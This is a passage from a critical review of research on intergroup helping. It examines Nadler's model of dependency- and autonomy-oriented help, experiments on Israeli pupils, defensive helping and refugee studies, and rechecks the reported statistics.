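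- Higher-status groups switch from full solutions to tools when their lead comes under threat.
- People who barely identify with their group resist full solutions as strongly as its most committed members. This would damage the 2006 addition but leave the 2002 model standing.

Nadler could explain away many other results. If a lower-status group took a full solution while trying to catch up, perhaps it needed the help badly or expected to return the favour. If a higher-status group happily took help from a lower-status one, perhaps the matter was minor or, as with Peleg's Jewish students, it did not feel threatened. If a threatened group cut off help altogether, perhaps it had chosen to defend its rank directly. Each explanation is reasonable, and some are surely right, but almost any theory can be rescued by adding such explanations only after a prediction fails. Researchers can avoid this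 by measuring need, threat and the importance of the task, and predicting the effect of each, before they offer any help.

Help-seeking by people who identify strongly with their group is harder to explain with the model. Wakefield, Hopkins and Greenwood (2014), in *Help-Seeking Helps*, asked whether even these people will seek help from a judgmental outgroup if doing so can disprove a stereotype. They presented participants with one of two negative stereotypes of their group, only one of which they could disprove by seeking help. For example, people whose neighbours think them too proud to ask for anything can prove the neighbours wrong by asking. The first study, with 43 participants, showed that people understood this strategic use of help. Nadler thinks that tools can support a positive social identity, but his predictions depend on the kind of help and on how people see the status gap,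 not on what the other group already thinks of them. If asking can disprove a stereotype, researchers also need to know the stereotype to predict who will ask.

A higher-status group's denial that it cares about rank would be weak evidence about whether it does. Nadler thinks such a group may offer help that preserves its position "unbeknownst to itself", and an engineer who sincerely wants to help could still find repairs more appealing than teaching. This is plausible, but it means researchers can't simply ask givers about their motives and have to infer them from how the choice of help changes with threat to the group's status.

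Nadler wrote in 2002 that the model covers only the aspect of intergroup helping that unequal power affects. Halabi and Nadler (2017), in *The Intergroup Status as Helping Relations Model*, also grant that giving help is "often an expression of true caring". Neither statement includes an estimate of how often power is the main motive, so we can't use the model to determine why a particular crew repaired a pump. Kind engineers and engineers who want to protect their lead could do the same repair. It would be more informative to see whether they still agreed to teach once the poorer town had opened its college.

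## When lower-status groups resent or refuse help

*Social Stigma and the Potential Costs of Assumptive Help* (Schneider et al., 1996), published six years before Nadler's model, examined how Black students react to help they have not asked for. Black and White students either received such help from a White student or received none. The helper had no sign that the recipient was struggling, so a Black student might reasonably wonder whether the White student offered help because of race. Schneider and colleagues predicted that the help would lower Black students' self-esteem and mood, and would hurt White students less. In their abstract, they claim support on one measure, competence-based self-esteem, which is how capable people feel.

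Because the helper was White, the result has two possible explanations. Black students may have minded help from someone outside their racial group, or they may have minded unrequested help from anyone because of a stereotype about their ability. Including Black helpers would have distinguished these explanations. Nadler and Halabi summarise the experiment as if it had included them, but the abstract mentions only White helpers. They also cite Halabi's 2003 master's thesis, in which Arab Israelis rated themselves lower after help from a Jewish Israeli than after help from another Arab Israeli.

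Unrequested help can also make people feel worse when no group gap is involved. *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood* (Sierksma and Shutts, 2025) describes an experiment in which girls aged 6 to 11 felt less smart after an experimenter helped them, unasked, with a paper-folding task. To test the intergroup helping model, researchers therefore have to check whether lower-status recipients dislike unrequested help more when the status gap looks open to change, not just whether recipients dislike it. Nadler and Halabi ran four experiments on this prediction, and the first three measured only how people reacted to answers they had not asked for.

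### Four answers in an envelope

In the first experiment, Nadler and Halabi had 67 Israeli undergraduates estimate numbers of dots. They then told all the students that they were "specific perceivers" and that this type had less talent for integrative thinking than "global perceivers". To make the gap look stable, they told some students that people usually get the same result each time they take the dot test. They told the others that results could change from test to test.

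Each student then saw 20 anagrams, 12 of them extremely difficult, for five seconds apiece. Students needed ten correct answers to reach a further stage with a chance of a large cash prize. The computer told every student that they had solved eight and that a global perceiver in another room had solved 14. Half the students then received an envelope from this invented partner, containing the note "It seems that you're having some difficulty—let me help" and the solutions to four hard anagrams. Those four answers would have raised a student's score from 8 to 12, enough to reach the further stage.

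The students next rated their mood on 7-point scales, split an imaginary 3,000 shekels (about $700) between a member of each group, and gave their opinion of global perceivers.

| | Help, unstable gap | Help, stable gap | No help, unstable gap | No help, stable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood (higher is better) | 3.20 | 4.58 | 4.10 | 4.80 |
| Share who gave their own group more money | 62.5% | 23.5% | 47% | 30% |
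| How alike global perceivers seemed | 4.70 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.60 |
| How aggressive they seemed (lower means more aggressive) | 3.60 | 4.50 | 4.60 | 4.40 |

Students who got help while the status gap looked unstable felt worst and favoured their own group most often. They also saw global perceivers as more alike and more aggressive than the other students did. Nadler and Halabi suggest that these recipients felt the helper was forcing generosity on them.

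Thirteen students wrote a note back. The six who had received help and thought the gap was stable all sent thanks or hopes for future cooperation. The three who had received help and thought it was unstable all wrote some version of "Thanks, but I can handle it myself." Three notes are too few to prove anything, but they are the most direct sign of resentment in the experiment. It is unclear whether the students resented the answers, the remark about their difficulties that came in the same envelope, or both.

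### A Jewish or an Arab examiner

Laboratory groups that exist for an hour may not tell us much about groups with a long history. Nadler and Halabi therefore ran their second experiment with 71 Arab Israeli pupils aged 16 and 17, at the pupils' own school. The pupils read a page about the psychometric tests that Israeli universities use for admission. At the end, they read that Arab students scored lower on average than Jewish students. Some pupils then read that the gap had stayed constant over the years, and others that it was steadily narrowing.

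A test administrator then gave them 12 problems. He introduced himself as Jewish to half the pupils and, using another name, as Arab to the other half. After six minutes, he walked between the booths and discreetly pointed to the correct answers to four of the hardest problems. He did not know which version of the page each pupil had read, which reduces the risk that he treated pupils differently because of it.

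Afterwards the pupils rated their mood and their opinion of Israeli Jews. They also divided 1,000 shekels between an Arab school and a Jewish school in each of four pairs.

| | Jewish helper, closing gap | Jewish helper, constant gap | Arab helper, closing gap | Arab helper, constant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood (higher is better) | 4.26 | 5.48 | 5.24 | 5.54 |
| Extra shekels for the Arab school | 554 | 253 | 296 | 200 |
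| Opinion of Israeli Jews (higher is better) | 2.75 | 4.33 | 4.32 | 4.55 |

Pupils who read that the gap was closing and then got answers from a Jewish examiner felt worse than the others, thought less of Jews and favoured Arab schools most. But every pupil got help. Without a group that got none, the experiment can't rule out that pupils who had just read about Arabs catching up may have felt uncomfortable with a Jewish examiner whether he helped them or not. The anagram experiment had such a group but no helper from the students' own group. Nadler and Halabi argue that each experiment makes up for what the other lacks, which is reasonable if both sets of results are reliable.

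Their third experiment left out the information about the gap and instead varied how strongly pupils identified with their group. Half of 64 Arab pupils read about Arab contributions to medicine, mathematics and the arts, and the rest read a neutral text. Those who read about Arab contributions agreed more strongly that they were proud to be Arab (6.62 against 4.18 out of 7). Their mood averaged 4.34 after help from a Jewish examiner and 5.39 after help from an Arab one. Among pupils who read the neutral text, the averages were 5.14 and 5.36. Opinions of Jews followed a similar pattern.

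Reading about Arab achievements might have raised pupils' view of their group's status as well as their attachment to it. Nadler and Halabi reply that they found consistent results in their last experiment, where they strengthened identification by stressing how committed students were to their school. But that text also praised the school, so it could have raised students' view of the school's status too.

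### Answer, hint or nothing

In their last experiment, Nadler and Halabi told 56 students at a high school in northern Israel that researchers were comparing their school with a prestigious one in Haifa. They told some students that their school had done consistently worse for five years, and others that the gap had narrowed steadily over that time. Half the students then read an article praising their school and the loyalty of its students, while the other half read about environmental issues.

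Each student got five arithmetic problems, three of which had no solution. For each problem they failed to solve, they could choose to get the answer from a student at the Haifa school, a hint from that student, or no help. Nadler and Halabi report the average number of times students chose the answer and the average for no help, but not the average for hints. Since each student made three choices, the three averages must add up to 3, so the hint averages in the last column of this table are 3 minus the other two.

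| Students | Gap | Nothing | Answer | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read about their own school | Constant | 0.36 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| Read about their own school | Closing | 1.31 | 0.00 | 1.69 |
| Read about the environment | Constant | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Read about the environment | Closing | 0.50 | 1.43 | 1.07 |

Among students who had read about their own school, those who thought it was catching up never asked for an answer, while those who thought the gap was constant asked for answers to about 40% of the problems they couldn't solve.

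The model predicts this, and it also predicts that these students will not mind hints. Requests for hints did hold up, rising slightly from 1.43 to 1.69. But if students avoided answers only to stay independent, we might expect them to ask for hints instead. Between the two rows, requests for answers fell by 1.21 per student, while requests for hints rose by only 0.26 and refusals rose by 0.95, nearly four-fifths of the drop in requests for answers. The two conditions had different students, so nobody observed anyone change their mind. Still, strongly identified students who thought their school was catching up asked for less help overall, not just a different kind.

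This result fits the 2006 version of Nadler's prediction, because only answers became unpopular. It also partly fits the 2002 version, which predicts reluctance about tools as well unless the need is great. The stakes were low, so students could easily do without help. Alternatively, students who wanted an answer just to get the problem over with may have had no use for a hint.

This result rests on little data. Among students who read about their school, the averages and statistical tests are consistent with 14 who heard that the gap was constant and 13 who heard that it was closing. Those 13 made 39 choices, 17 for no help and 22 for a hint. The rise in hints is about three choices, the number that one student made, so it would be unwise to conclude that the closing gap made hints more popular.

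The students also answered questions about their sense of belonging to the school just before deciding whether to ask a rival for help. Some may have guessed what a loyal pupil was supposed to do, which would explain the refusals without any threat to social identity. Such loyalty probably affects real requests for help too, though.

Refusing help is also a quieter protest than complaining, which can draw disapproval. *Thanks, But No Thanks*, a paper on women's responses to benevolent sexism (treatment that seems kind but assumes women need looking after), cites research in which people judged women negatively for speaking out about it. Some women may therefore prefer to avoid situations where men could offer such help, and researchers who looked only for open complaints would miss them.

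### Checking the statistics

Most claims in these experiments are about *interactions*, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, the model implies that an unstable gap will lower mood more among people who receive help than among people who don't. Researchers test for interactions with a statistic called F, and a larger F is harder to attribute to chance. The *p-value* is the probability of getting an F at least that large if there were no real interaction. By convention, psychologists call a result significant when p is below .05.

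The table lists each interaction with the F that Nadler and Halabi report and the p-value calculated from it. The last column gives the F implied by the averages and standard deviations (how much individuals vary around the average) in their tables.

| Experiment | Measure | Printed F | p from printed F | F from printed averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | Mood | 3.80 | .056 | 2.2 |
| Anagrams | Global perceivers' aggressiveness | 3.70 | .059 | 3.6 |
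| Anagrams | How alike they seemed | 8.27 | .006 | 8.3 |
| Closing test gap | Mood | 3.97 | .050 | 4.0 |
| Closing test gap | Money for Arab schools | 7.27 | .009 | 2.0 |
| Closing test gap | Opinion of Jews | 5.24 | .025 | 5.4 |
| Arab pride | Mood | 1.92 | .17 | 2.5 |
| Arab pride | Money for Arab schools | 4.09 | .048 | 2.7 |
| Arab pride | Opinion of Jews | 4.41 | .040 | 3.9 |
| Rival schools | Choosing no help | 6.15 | .016 | no standard deviations given |

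Nadler and Halabi report the first two results, and the mood result in the closing-gap experiment, as significant at .05. All three p-values are in fact slightly above .05, the last by less than .001. The difference between .049 and .056 matters little, but the evidence on mood, which they present first each time, is still borderline at best.

The mismatches in the last column matter more. In the anagram experiment, the printed averages and standard deviations give a mood interaction of about 2.2, with a p-value of about .14. Students who received no help also felt worse when the gap was unstable, averaging 4.10 against 4.80. Nadler and Halabi call this difference non-significant, but the test they used for the students who received help would give it a p-value of about .03. An unstable ranking may have been unpleasant for everyone in the lower group, whether or not they received help.

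In the closing-gap experiment, Nadler and Halabi print an F of 7.27 for the interaction with the helper on the money pupils gave to Arab schools, but their averages imply an F of about 2.0 (p of about .17). The printed F almost exactly matches the 7.3 or so that the averages imply for a different effect, in which pupils who read that the gap was closing favoured Arab schools more, whoever had helped them. Nadler and Halabi do report a significant interaction, with an F of 6.29, when they score the same choices another way, but they print no averages for it. In the pride experiment, the money result also weakens when recalculated from the averages, to a p-value of about .11. Their text and table also give different averages for pupils' opinions of Jews. The averages in the text reproduce their tests fairly well, so the mistake is probably in the table, whose averages would make the interaction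 almost disappear.

Any of these could be a misprint in a standard deviation rather than an error in the test. Most of the other figures match closely, and the clearest results hold up. The students who got help under an unstable ranking saw the other group as more alike, the pupils helped by a Jewish examiner thought worse of Jews when the gap was closing, and the loyal students refused more. The contrast in requests for answers also looks sound. Nadler and Halabi tested it within each half of the sample, not as an interaction, but a rough calculation from their figures puts the interaction well past the usual threshold for significance.

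These experiments had few participants per condition. In *A Social Identity Threat Perspective on being the Target of Generosity*, Sandstrom, Schmader and colleagues criticise a 1976 experiment by Fisher and Nadler, and many like it from the same period, for using fewer than 20 participants per condition and for treating non-significant comparisons as effects. Thirty years later, Nadler and Halabi had between 13 and about 18 per condition. With 16 people in each of two conditions, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is very large for psychology. Experiments of this size will usually miss smaller effects and tend to overestimate those that reach significance.

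They also rely on comparisons between pairs of conditions when the interaction is not significant. In the pride experiment, for example, the mood interaction had a p-value of .17, but they still reported that mood depended significantly on the helper among pupils who had read about Arab achievements and not among the rest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one difference can be significant and another not even when the two are almost the same size. They had predicted these comparisons, which partly justifies relying on them.

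### What else a closing gap tells people

Nadler and Halabi acknowledge that news of a closing gap may also raise a group's perceived rank or its members' pride. In response, they point to the anagram experiment and say that other researchers had varied stability in similar ways, and that their own checks showed participants understood the information as intended.

But researchers who used similar methods may share the problem, and how useful the checks are depends on what they measured. In the school experiment, one of the two questions asked how likely graduates of each school were to get into prestigious university departments, which is close to asking which school ranks higher. A student who had come to think better of the school would give the same answers as one who had come to think its position was unstable.

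The anagram experiment is Nadler and Halabi's best reply, but it has its own difficulty. In it, they told students that a person's type could change from one test to the next, so a student could easily conclude that they might be a global perceiver next time. In Tajfel and Turner's terms, that would make the boundary between the groups permeable, and permeable boundaries are supposed to encourage people to leave their group rather than defend it. Students might also infer that the dot test was unreliable, and would then find an offer of help based on it rather irritating.

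Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some participants that their group ranks higher than they had thought but that its position is fixed. If these participants resented being given answers as much as people who heard that the gap was closing, perceived rank would explain the resentment that Nadler attributes to perceived stability.

### Evidence from other laboratories

No other team seems to have published a direct replication of any of the four experiments, using the same procedure with a larger sample. This is a serious gap because so much later work cites the experiments, and because both authors worked in Israel with only Israeli participants. Other researchers have tested related ideas with different methods. *Dependency-Oriented Versus Autonomy-Oriented Help* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Wiley and Dunne in which women significantly preferred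 autonomy-oriented help from men only if they identified strongly with feminists. Nadler and Halabi expected this kind of difference between strong and weak identifiers.

Sandstrom and colleagues studied gifts of money from richer people in four much larger samples. In the first, 218 students each swapped a sheet about their background with another student, who was really an actor claiming to be well off. The actor then appeared to decide how to split $10. Among students who got $8, those who saw themselves as lower in socioeconomic status than other students attributed the gift to pity more often. Students who got $8 also felt more embarrassed and ashamed than those who got $5. The researchers had predicted that a generous gift would hurt poorer students most, but this interaction was not significant for feelings. They also found no clear evidence that poorer recipients thought less of themselves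 or of the giver.

In the fourth study, all 142 students received $8, but only some had exchanged information about status with the giver beforehand. Those students attributed the gift to pity much more than the others did (3.72 against 2.37 on a 7-point scale). Yet they felt no worse, with differences of only 0.02 and 0.04 standard deviations on the two measures of feeling. Sandstrom and colleagues argue that pity did hurt, but that something else about the exchange offset it. They may be right, because students who felt more pitied also felt more self-conscious, but this correlation can't show that pity caused the self-consciousness.

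In two further studies, 331 and 426 adults recalled a generous gift. The poorer people felt next to the giver, the more they attributed the gift to pity, but the direct effect on their feelings varied between the studies. Across all four studies, recipients reliably noticed what a gift implied about their rank, but felt bad about it much less reliably. These results don't contradict Nadler and Halabi, because the gifts were money, which may be neither a full solution nor a tool, and the studies didn't vary whether the status gap looked stable. But they are a reason to doubt that help lowers mood as much as small experiments suggest.

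### What recipients think the helper wants

In Nadler's account, recipients who want equality refuse full solutions because dependence conflicts with that aim. Shi and colleagues propose a second reason: recipients may trust an offer of a full solution less because they suspect the helper wants to keep a higher status. The two reasons predict different responses when the helper has no interest in the groups' ranking, such as a retired engineer from a distant country. Recipients who mind depending on others should still be reluctant to accept a full solution, but those who mind the motive should accept it.

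Shi and colleagues ran three online experiments in which 677 Chinese adults judged "Country X", an invented country said to have helped China develop its science and technology. In the first experiment, 120 people read a news-style text about 162 aid projects. In one version, 45% of the projects were technology licences, 41% were staff training, and the rest were finished products or critical components such as chips. The other version reversed the proportions, so most of the projects supplied products or components.

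Readers rated Country X much warmer when it mainly shared know-how than when it mainly supplied finished products (5.30 against 3.58 out of 7, a difference of 1.18 standard deviations). They also rated it more competent (5.91 against 5.22). People who read about finished products were more likely to think that Country X wanted to keep its international position, and less likely to think that it was being altruistic. The researchers estimated that these inferred motives accounted for about three-quarters of the difference in warmth. The suspicion that Country X wanted to keep its position mattered mainly because it made the help look less altruistic, and explained almost none of the difference on its own.

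The materials account for part of the size of the effect. The text described the finished products as "monopolistic", a loaded word, and participants had to say whether Country X's support had deepened China's technological dependence before they gave their ratings. Shi and colleagues later realised that this question might suggest that one kind of help was better, and then used more neutral wording. They also measured the motives participants attributed to Country X instead of varying them, so the influence could run the other way. Someone who already dislikes Country X will find it easy to think its motives are selfish.

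In the second experiment, Country X also asked China for help in return. Participants again preferred a country that offered know-how, rating its warmth at about 5.2, against 4.0 for one that offered finished products. They gave the lowest rating, 3.72, to a country that supplied finished products while asking for know-how. The researchers had expected this, but the interaction between the help offered and the help requested was not significant on any measure. The paper's abstract describes the result as a reaction to helpers who ignored requests for autonomy-oriented help, although in the experiment the helper made the requests.

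Participants suspected the helping country of wanting to keep its status both when it mainly offered know-how (about 4.9 out of 7) and, more strongly, when it mainly offered products (5.6). The researchers dropped 182 of the 495 people they recruited for misremembering the text or rating the help in a way that did not match it. Excluding careless readers can be justified because they add noise, but these exclusions also removed people who had read the text and not found the two kinds of help very different. This probably makes the remaining differences look larger than they would be among all readers.

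The third experiment, with 244 people, varied what the help was for and left out the questions about motives. When Country X helped with the design of computer chips, participants saw it as warmer if it shared know-how, and were more willing to accept its help as a result. When it helped with olive oil, the kind of help made no difference to warmth. Shi and colleagues conclude that the more a group needs help, the more likely it is to refuse it, which they call a "help-receiving paradox". This goes beyond the results they report, which show only that the kind of help matters more when the subject is important. People could want help with chips more than help with olive oil and still be choosy about its form.

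The difference in warmth was smaller here than in the first experiment, which the researchers attributed to leaving out the questions about motives. If they are right, those questions made people more suspicious, and recipients who are not prompted may think less about why someone is helping them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also used different texts. There is better evidence that motives matter in some way, at least for help between individuals. FORRT's *The Effects of Helper Intention on Gratitude and Indebtedness*, a page in an online atlas of replications, records that in 2025 Chan and colleagues successfully replicated a 2006 study by Tsang. They found that a helper's intention to help was more closely tied to gratitude than to a feeling of debt.

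It is doubtful that any of this tests Nadler's model. In the published peer reviews of Shi and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected that the researchers discuss groups of unequal power but left power out of their experiments. The reviewer also asked whether economic dealings between countries count as help. Nobody told the participants that Country X ranked above China or that the gap between them was closing. The experiments therefore show that people infer motives from the kind of help, but not that they do so more when they hope to catch up.

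Some evidence comes from groups that do differ in power. In a 2016 study cited by Shi and colleagues, Halabi, Dovidio and Nadler asked people to imagine Jewish Israelis offering help to Arab Israelis. Arab participants were more likely than Jewish ones to see the offer as a way to dominate Arabs and keep them dependent.

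## Why higher-status groups offer the kind of help they do

Arab participants' suspicion that Jewish Israelis offer help in order to dominate them may be right, but it isn't evidence of what the helpers want. Helpers may not know their own motives, so researchers have either changed how secure a group's higher status looks or measured how threatened its members feel, and then checked whether the help those members offer varies with it.

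### Helping a rival school

People engage in *defensive helping* when they help another group because its progress threatens their own group's status. Nadler, Harpaz-Gorodeisky and Ben-David introduced the idea in *Defensive Helping* (2009), which reports three experiments with 255 Israeli high-school pupils aged 16 to 18. A 2007 chapter by Nadler and colleagues describes what appear to be the same experiments in more detail.

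The first study used groups that existed only for the session. The experimenters sorted participants into people who supposedly overestimate and people who supposedly underestimate, then varied how threatened each group's status seemed and how strongly participants identified with their group. Each participant acted as a test administrator who could help a member of the other group with 8 of 12 problems. Participants who identified strongly with their group and had just learned of a serious threat to its status gave the most help, and they gave it to the group that posed the threat.

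People who feel bad sometimes help others to cheer themselves up, and a threat to one's group is unpleasant, so mood might explain this result. The second experiment tested this in real schools. Some pupils learned that another school threatened their own school's academic standing and could then help someone from that school. Others learned of the same threat but could help someone from an uninvolved school, and a control group faced no threat. Among pupils who identified strongly with their school, help averaged 5.8 for the rival, 2.9 for the uninvolved school and 3.5 in the control group. If a bad mood were the reason, the uninvolved school should have received more help too.

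These pupils also helped the rival as much with easy problems as with hard ones. That is strange if they only wanted to be useful, because a school that does well enough to be a threat hardly needs help with easy problems. They may have been showing what they knew, although hard problems would have shown it better. Neither experiment can show a preference for full solutions, though, because Nadler and colleagues report only how much help participants gave.

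The third experiment added a choice of what help to give. Pupils learned that the gap between their school and a lower-status school in the same region, the Negev, had either narrowed or stayed the same. They then read praise of their own school, praise of the region's schools in general or a neutral text. After that, they could give a pupil at the other school full solutions, hints or nothing. The table shows the average number of full solutions they gave.

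| What pupils had read | Gap closing | Gap constant |
|---|---|---|
| Praise of their own school | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Praise of the region's schools | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Neutral text | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Pupils who had read praise of their own school gave about twice as many full solutions when the gap was closing as when it was constant, and fewer hints (1.8 against 3.2). Full solutions and hints together totalled 5.3 when the gap was closing and 5.0 when it was constant, so the threat changed the kind of help these pupils gave much more than the amount. This supports Nadler's original prediction about the kind of help better than the later prediction that threatened groups will also give more.

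The abstract of *Defensive Helping* says that a shared identity reversed the pattern, so that pupils chose autonomy-oriented help. The averages for full solutions support a more modest claim. When the gap was closing, pupils who had read about the region gave an average of 1.0 full solutions, compared with 1.2 for those who had read the neutral text. Reminding pupils of what the two schools had in common therefore had little more effect than the neutral text. Praise of their own school was the condition that stood out, so a head teacher who wanted pupils to share methods with a rival school might do nearly as well by avoiding such praise as by emphasizing the shared region.

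If the three experiments were about the same size, the last had around 14 pupils per condition, as few as in Nadler and Halabi's experiments on recipients. As in those experiments, the praise may also have raised pupils' view of their school's rank. Still, the difference between 3.5 and 1.8 is large and significant at .01, and it is the most direct evidence that a threatened group switches from tools to full solutions.

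### When threat makes people give less

A threat to group status reduced helping in a longer and more bitter rivalry than one between schools. Halabi, Dovidio and Nadler (2008), in *When and How Do High Status Group Members Offer Help*, asked 99 Jewish participants how likely they were to help Arab and Jewish students in various situations, and whether any help they gave would be dependency-oriented or autonomy-oriented. The researchers also examined the effects of this threat and of *social dominance orientation*, a general preference for some groups to rank above others.

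People with a stronger preference for hierarchy offered less help to Arab students, particularly when they felt that their group's status was under threat, but not to Jewish students. When they did say they would help, they were more likely to choose dependency-oriented help for Arab students than for Jewish ones. Nadler would predict this choice, since dependency-oriented help is supposed to preserve the hierarchy these people want. But offering less help, especially under threat, looks like the opposite of defensive helping, in which the people most attached to their group respond to a threat by being generous to its source.

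Nadler and colleagues' idea that people openly defend a lead when they think it is fair could reconcile the two, since someone who likes hierarchies probably thinks this one is fair. But Halabi and colleagues' result would support the model only if they had measured how fair each participant thought the gap was and used that to predict who would refuse.

Another, simpler reason may be that helping someone over a longer period takes time and money, and people who feel threatened may become less willing to spend either on outsiders. The pupils only gave away answers to test problems, which required no sacrifice. Sirola and Pitesa (2017), in *Economic Downturns Undermine Workplace Helping by Promoting a Zero-Sum Construal of Success*, argue that signs of a weak economy lead employees to think that one person's success leaves less for everyone else, which makes them less inclined to help. Their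 argument concerns colleagues rather than rival groups, so neither side has a rank to defend. But the reasoning applies more strongly to tools than to full solutions. If an employee thinks promotions are limited, doing a task for a colleague takes only an afternoon, but teaching her to do it may help her win the promotion he wants.

The same reasoning applies when a majority thinks immigrants are competing for its jobs. Jackson and Esses (2000) studied how perceived economic competition affects people's willingness to help empower immigrants. Knab and colleagues cite their work as support for the idea that people who feel threatened by a minority are more likely to offer it dependency-oriented help than autonomy-oriented help. The intergroup helping model predicts this preference, but workers who don't care about their group's standing could share it, since food parcels, unlike job training,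 don't help immigrants compete for their jobs.

Researchers have found it hard to separate concern for rank from material interest outside the laboratory. In *On helping lower status out-groups*, Cunningham and Platow found that higher-status participants were less favourable to empowering a lower-status group when their own lead was unstable. They discuss their findings in light of both social identity theory and the older theory that groups clash over resources. The school experiments separate the two motives better, because it is hard to see what a pupil loses materially when a student at another school learns how to solve a puzzle.

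The two motives are also mixed in poverty programmes. Ferolino (2018), in *Give Them Fish or Teach Them to Fish*, recruited 72 students in Cebu City from well-off Filipino households, judged by signs such as household help, at least two air-conditioning units and holidays abroad. Half read a fake newspaper editorial saying the gap between rich and poor was narrowing fast, and half read one saying it was not. They then said whether they would support tax rises of no more than 0.75% each to pay for help with college, work, healthcare and housing.

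This design has the advantage of holding cost fairly constant. For example, each kind of college programme would have added 0.75% to the participants' taxes, so they could not have preferred one because it was cheaper. But the participants were about 21 years old and probably paid little tax. Ferolino also says the second editorial was about a widening gap, although its text called the gap unchanging. A widening gap could have made these students feel guilty as well as safe.

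The items don't always match Nadler's distinction. Ferolino counted loans for the first year of college as dependency-oriented, along with five-month job contracts and loans to rent a house. These items all provide temporary benefits, but a loan that gets someone into college looks more like a tool. A second study used real cash programmes, some of which paid families only if they met conditions such as sending their children to school and getting them vaccinated. Such payments are hard to classify because the conditions may build the children's capacity while taking decisions away from their parents. Ferolino concludes that better-off people's attitudes to such programmes depend on how stable they think the gap between rich and poor is. That may well be true, but it is a wider claim than Nadler's about full solutions and tools.

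### Refugees and what one's friends think

Knab and colleagues proposed another explanation for why threatened people sometimes help more and sometimes less. They argue that it depends on *social norms*, meaning the views and behaviour that people think others around them expect. Someone who feels threatened by refugees but has friends who think everyone should help them could offer full solutions, and so look generous without helping refugees to become equals. If their friends don't care about helping, the same person can refuse.

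They tested this in four studies with 960 people in Germany and Israel. They then recruited 409 Jewish Israelis for a study about Arab Israelis, for which the reported sample was 365. In the first study, participants rated how much refugees threatened their country's economy, public safety and way of life. They also estimated how many of their friends and family held various views about helping refugees, and then said whether they would support different kinds of help.

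The table shows how support for full solutions changed with each one-point rise in threat. A negative number means that people who were more threatened supported them less. Strong norms are one standard deviation above the study's average, and weak norms are one below. The last two columns give the overall correlation between threat and support for each kind of help.

| Study | p for the interaction | Change, weak norms | Change, strong norms | Threat and full solutions | Threat and tools |
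|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: Germans, refugees | <.001 | −0.33 | +0.17 (p = .088) | −.21 | −.64 |
| 1b: Jewish Israelis, refugees | .034 | −0.34 | −0.18 | −.43 | −.63 |
| 2a: Residents near a German shelter | <.001 | −0.31 | +0.29 (p = .065) | −.09 | −.51 |
| 2b: Germans, Ukrainian refugees | .119 | not reported | not reported | .12 | −.63 |
| 3: Jewish Israelis, Arab Israelis | .022 | −0.55 | −0.41 | −.63 | −.65 |
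| All studies pooled | <.001 | −0.21 | +0.18 | not reported | not reported |

In four of the five studies, threat reduced support for full solutions significantly less among people who thought their friends favoured helping. No study found this interaction between threat and norms for support for tools. No single study clearly showed the stronger effect that the paper's title, *A wolf in sheep's clothing?*, suggests, which is that threatened people under pressure to help will offer more full solutions than people who don't feel threatened. In Germany, the increase was not statistically significant either time the researchers reported it, and they say that the result in Study 1a offers only weak support. In Israel, threatened people supported full solutions less even when norms were strong.

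Only the pooled analysis of 1,322 people shows a significant increase, and pooling the two countries may have helped produce it. The Israelis felt more threatened than the Germans and also supported full solutions more overall, possibly for reasons unrelated to threat. In a combined sample, this difference between countries can look like an effect of threat on individuals. The first German study also seems to have measured threat on a scale of 1 to 5 and the Israeli studies on a scale of 1 to 7, so one point doesn't mean the same thing in all the studies unless the researchers rescaled the answers.

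Knab and colleagues suggest that the pattern differed in Israel because threat there was already high and norms favouring help were weak. Perhaps people who feel mildly uneasy will still support a petition for food coupons, while people who are very frightened don't want to help at all. This is plausible, but comparing two countries can't show that the level of threat is the reason, since Germany and Israel differ in many other ways.

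The steadier result is in the last column. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported tools, with a correlation between −.51 and −.65 in every study. In Germany, support for full solutions fell much less. The lower reliability of the questions about full solutions doesn't fully explain this difference, because correcting for reliability in Study 1a still gives correlations of about −.26 for full solutions and −.68 for tools. Threatened Germans therefore did lean toward dependency-oriented help, but mainly because they supported tools less. In Study 3, Jewish Israelis who felt threatened by Arab Israelis were less supportive of both kinds of help, to about the same degree.

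It is uncertain whether threat causes any of this. People who dislike refugees for other reasons may both call them a threat and refuse to sign petitions for them. Most people also don't know exactly what their friends think and may assume that their friends agree with them. Study 2a partly addresses this by following 110 people who lived near a new shelter for Ukrainians. Threat and norms at the start predicted support for full solutions one week later and again about eight weeks after that (p = .021). Early support for full solutions did not significantly predict later threat and norms, but with p = .10 in such a small sample, the reverse may still be partly true. Knab and colleagues also report an experiment in a supplement, in which participants in a threat condition were more likely than a control group to favour dependency-oriented help if they perceived strong norms. This experiment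 is the best evidence for the causal claim and deserves a larger follow-up.

Even if threat is the cause, it differs from the threat in Nadler's model, which is a higher-status group's fear of losing its rank. People can agree that refugees threaten public safety without thinking that refugees will soon overtake Germans in wealth or education, and hardly anyone believes they will. Study 3 comes closer to Nadler's model because Arab Israelis are a fifth of Israel's population and a long-standing lower-status group, but its questions differed only in the name of the group.

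Norms also did not reliably stop people from openly favouring their own side, and many threatened people seem to have seen no need to disguise it. The researchers asked, for example, whether it was more important to support organisations that help Germans than organisations that help refugees. Agreement rose with threat in every study, and the expected softening effect of strong norms disappeared when the researchers pooled the data.

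### When recipients look incapable

A helper who isn't defending their status may still give a full solution because the other person doesn't seem able to use a hint. Nadler himself, with Lily Chernyak-Hai, produced much of the evidence for this. Their *Helping Them Stay Where They Are* (2014) reports four experiments, which Flynn (2014) summarised.

In the first study, Israeli men and women solved problems online and learned that a partner had done well or badly on a similar task. They tended to offer guidance to partners who had done well and answers to those who had done badly. The partner also asked half of them for help, which made them like a strong partner more and a weak partner less.

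This experiment on its own is not much evidence of prejudice, because it is reasonable to give more complete help to someone who has just struggled with a similar task. The next two are more troubling because participants learned the partner's socioeconomic status. They took a request for help from a high-status person as a sign of motivation and expected that person to be independent in future, but they took the same request from a low-status person as a sign of weakness.

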